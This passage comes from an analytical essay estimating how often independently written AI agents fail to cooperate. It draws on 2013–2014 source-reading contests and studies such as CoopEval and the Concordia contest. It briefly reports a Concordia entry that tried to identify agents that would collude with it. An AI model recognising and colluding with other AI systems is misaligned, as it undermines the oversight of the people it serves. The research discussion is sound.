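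The best evidence for these judgements comes from an experiment on a different task. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Only 48 of the 69 programs compiled and passed all 200 screening tests. Those 48 failed on an average of 387 of a million further inputs, or 0.04%. Untested code from a coding agent is therefore fairly risky, but a short round of testing removes nearly all the faults. Some of the models were small and cheap, and the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, already have successors.

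The remaining faults tended to coincide. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, whereas independent faults would have produced about 115 such inputs. Ron and colleagues trace many of these shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Nshepperd's crash was a similar mistake, caused by a wrong guess about how the contest would run other people's code. Better programmers make fewer slips, but they still have to guess at rules the organiser never wrote down.

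Fixing the two best-documented mistakes, in Selbram's and nshepperd's programs, would still have left many pairs in the 2013 field failing to cooperate. Those two programs appear in 23 of the 78 pairs among the 13 programs left after the sorting. Even on the generous assumptions that put the minimum failure rate at 50%, 39 of the 78 pairs failed, so at least 16 of the 55 pairs without either program (29%) must have failed. Some of the other 11 authors weren't trying to cooperate, so 29% is not a failure rate for cooperative programs, but it does show that bugs were only part of the problem.

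An author's skill also seems to help agents that deal with strangers in conversation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams built agents to haggle, organise strikes and negotiate alliances with partners they had never met. Among the 20 teams that answered a survey afterwards, those that rated their own programming skills higher finished higher (a correlation of 0.81), while those that rated their own knowledge of game theory higher finished slightly lower (0.20). The sample is small and the ratings are subjective. Still, both experiments suggest that programs written by skilled authors, or by coding agents that test their work, would have a lower failure rate than the 2013 entries.

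### Shared origin

Strangers who ask the same model for a program may get the same design. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 in whether copies of one model were right or wrong on the same forecasting questions, and ten agents running on one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Models from different companies also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training texts, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes. However, these figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and all the models face the same outcomes. Two forecasters who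 answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had learned anything from the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that conclusions about excess agreement can change drastically with the baseline and set of models researchers choose.

Measurements on programs are closer to what we need. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, had 24 models write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming problems and estimated how many distinct algorithms each set contained. Human solutions scored 14.3, and those of the most varied model scored 4.8. These scores probably overstate the gap, because the researchers first thinned out the human solutions, mostly by keeping ones that differed from each other. Pooling the solutions of all 24 models added less variety than prompting one model well, because the models favoured whichever approach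 was more popular among humans. This result doesn't depend on the human score, and it suggests that switching to another company's model changes the design less than one might expect.

People who use a model as an assistant can keep more of the variety in their programs. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), participants with a model's help wrote more similar solutions to algorithmic tasks, even among correct solutions, but not to system design tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) offers an explanation from coding contests, where the choices programmers make themselves stay diverse and the choices they leave to the model converge on common defaults. A company that specifies which opponents to trust makes some of the design choices itself, unlike someone who asks for "a program that cooperates with other cooperative programs" and leaves the whole design to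 the model.

Convergence on a common design lowers the failure rate only if that design cooperates with itself. Suppose half of all pairs share one design and the other half fail 80% of the time. If the shared design cooperates with its copies, the overall failure rate is 40%. If it is a mimic whose fallback move is to defect, it always fails against its copies, and the overall rate is 90%. Sharing an algorithm also doesn't help programs that compare texts, because they cooperate only when the texts are identical.

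One result from *CoopEval* suggests that models don't reliably converge on the cooperative choice. It comes from the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by choosing a risky joint option and neither gains by leaving it. Two programs that each cooperate if the other does face much the same problem, because both cooperating and both defecting are stable. The six models, from four companies, averaged 3.67 points when paired with one another, compared with 5 for full cooperation. GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o regularly failed to reach the better outcome. The benchmark told the models to maximise their own points, but in a stag hunt this gives them no reason to avoid cooperation. The models couldn't read each other's code or prompts, and being able to do so might have helped them cooperate.

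### Contact before play

Contest entries met once, and their programmers couldn't change them afterwards. Deployed agents could test against each other, follow a published standard, or agree on terms before they act. *CoopEval* shows how much such arrangements can matter, although its models were trying to earn points rather than to cooperate for its own sake. The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperating that the models achieved across four dilemmas, and the share of their moves in the prisoner's dilemma that were cooperative. The second can be calculated easily from the payoffs, because each cooperative move in this version adds exactly one point to the pair's total.

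| Arrangement | Gain achieved, four dilemmas | Cooperative moves, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% |
| New partner each round, with records of the partner's past games and of those partners' games | 23% | 36% |
| New partner each round, with records of the partner's past games only | 32% | 41% |
| Same partner for many rounds | 59% | 77% |
| A mediator that moves for players who delegate to it | 70% | 83% |
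| A contract that attaches payments to moves | 80% | 84% |

Mediators and contracts worked best, and both involve contact between players before play. Each model proposed a mediator or contract, the players voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game. In most of the dilemmas, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. A mediator that cooperates only if everyone delegates to it works much like the text-comparing program, except that the players choose the text together.

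Records of past behaviour helped much less, and adding more history lowered cooperation further. This is a bad sign for agents that deal with many strangers, whose situation is closer to the second and third rows of the table than to the fourth. Even the better arrangements don't guarantee cooperation. *CoopEval* proves that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium under mediation, contracts and repeated play, but mutual defection remains one too.

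Practice against some partners may not carry over to others. Teams in the Concordia contest could submit an agent every day for two months, see its score against the organisers' practice partners and watch the leaderboard. Several teams scored markedly lower against partners and scenarios that the organisers had held back, and Smith and colleagues suggest that these teams had fitted their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. Contact therefore lowers the failure rate mainly among agents that have had contact or that follow the same standard. For the same reason, the later versions in the Kimi-K2 experiment are weak evidence about first meetings.

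### Adversaries and stakes

The 2013 winner received about $50, so wrongly trusting an opponent cost an entrant almost nothing. A designer whose agent controls a bank account has more reason to add checks, and each check will reject some cooperative programs along with the exploitative ones.

By a rough calculation, this can quickly raise the failure rate. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and 10% of opponents are exploiters. Suppose also that a check catches all the exploiters but rejects a share r of the cooperative opponents, which then defect in return.

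1. Against each exploiter, the check saves 1 point, because the program gets 1 instead of 0.
2. Against each cooperative opponent that it rejects, the check loses 2 points, because the program gets 1 instead of 3.
3. The check is therefore worth adding if 0.1 × 1 is more than 0.9 × r × 2, which means that r must be below 5.6%.
4. If being exploited costs 10 points more than mutual defection, instead of 1, the check is worth adding as long as r is below 56%.

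If two cooperative authors both added checks at these limits, and the checks erred independently, about 11% of their pairs would fail to cooperate in the first case and 80% in the second. Most authors would look for a more accurate check than the limit requires, but the limit shows that sensible people may accept a high failure rate when the stakes are high.

The available evidence suggests the same. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, agents with cooperative instructions put much of their effort into guarding against exploitation, although their instructions told them to defend themselves. All six failures among Glass's conditional strategies involved at least one of the two strategies that judge how opponents treat third parties. selbram's check on its opponents rejected all of them.

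Trying to recognise allies did not obviously help entries in the Concordia contest. One entry included a way to detect copies of itself, and another tried to identify agents that would collude with it. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26, even though some scenarios gave an agent mostly its own copies as partners. Both entries had other unusual features, so the recognition rules may not explain their low ranks.

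Adversaries may also become rarer over time. *CoopEval* simulated users who switched to better-performing models. Under repeated play, mediation and contracts, 90% to 100% of outcomes became cooperative because models that defected or handled the arrangements badly lost their users. This would reduce the need for checks, but only after many rounds of switching, so agents would still need them in their first meetings.

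### The form of the agent

A deployed agent is more likely to be a language model with instructions, memory and tools than a short program with a fixed rule. Glass argues that a practical entrant in a source-reading contest today would send the opponent's code to an AI agent and act on its summary, and that what we know of any organisation's strategy is a similar summary. A renamed variable or two swapped branches wouldn't confuse an AI agent, so Ana's and Ben's failure would disappear, but the agent would occasionally misread the code.

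An opponent that reads and understands everything a team wrote may still predict the team's agent wrongly, because the agent may not do what its instructions imply. Concordia entrants wrote code around a shared language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and many found that an agent's words didn't match its later actions.

In the contest, it was hard to build agents that did well with unfamiliar partners. Agents averaged 0.43 on a scale where 1 is the highest possible score in a scenario, and only five did significantly better than the organisers' simple baseline. When those five and the baseline played one another, the entry originally ranked fourth came first, and the entry originally ranked first came fourth or last, depending on the ranking method. An agent's results with one set of partners were therefore a limited guide to its results with another.

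These scores can't be turned into a failure rate. Agents couldn't read each other's code, some scenarios included uncooperative partners on purpose, and a low score could come from poor bargaining or from a failure to cooperate. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and a company would now use a far more capable one. The contest is better evidence about the kinds of failure to expect than about how often they happen.

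Some deployed agents also won't belong in the pool, because their users will have asked for the highest payoff, not for cooperation.

### Two readings of the contests

One could argue that the contests overstate the failure rate because the entrants were amateurs working in their spare time, in a programming language that some of them barely knew. But the contests could also understate it, since many entrants had read the same forum, tutorial and handful of papers.

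| | If amateur entrants raised the rate | If shared ideas lowered the rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Main causes of failure** | Crashes, time-outs and untested assumptions | Programs that work as intended but make incompatible demands |
| **Skilled programmers rewrite the same designs** | The rate falls a lot | The rate barely changes |
| **Pairs from separate communities** | Fail about as often as pairs from one community | Fail more often |

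The 2013 contest partly supports the first reading, since nshepperd's crash and selbram's untested assumption both look like problems a coding agent would catch. The 2014 contest counts against it, because SimpleTFTseer and DMRB both ran correctly and still defected on each other. More skill would not have fixed that unless one author could have tested against the other's program.

The closest thing to a test of the second reading is the calculation from Glass's results, in which pairs within a settled community almost never failed to cooperate and pairs from two separate communities failed 35% of the time. The calculation depends on one researcher's texts and a model of how people switch strategies, so it shows that the effect is possible, not that it happened on the forum. Public discussion in 2013 also did some harm, because the tutorial on mimics encouraged BloodyShrimp's trap.

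Both readings could be right, because amateurs' mistakes and shared ideas affect different failures. The correction for mistakes applies to almost all deployed agents, since coding agents can now write and test the programs. The correction for shared ideas depends on who deploys the agents. If most users leave the design to one of a few models, their agents may have more in common than the forum's members did, and the contests would then overstate the failure rate for both reasons. If companies write their own rules about whom to trust and keep their security checks private until the agents meet, their agents may have much less in common, and a low failure rate in a contest would be a poor guide to how often they fail to cooperate.
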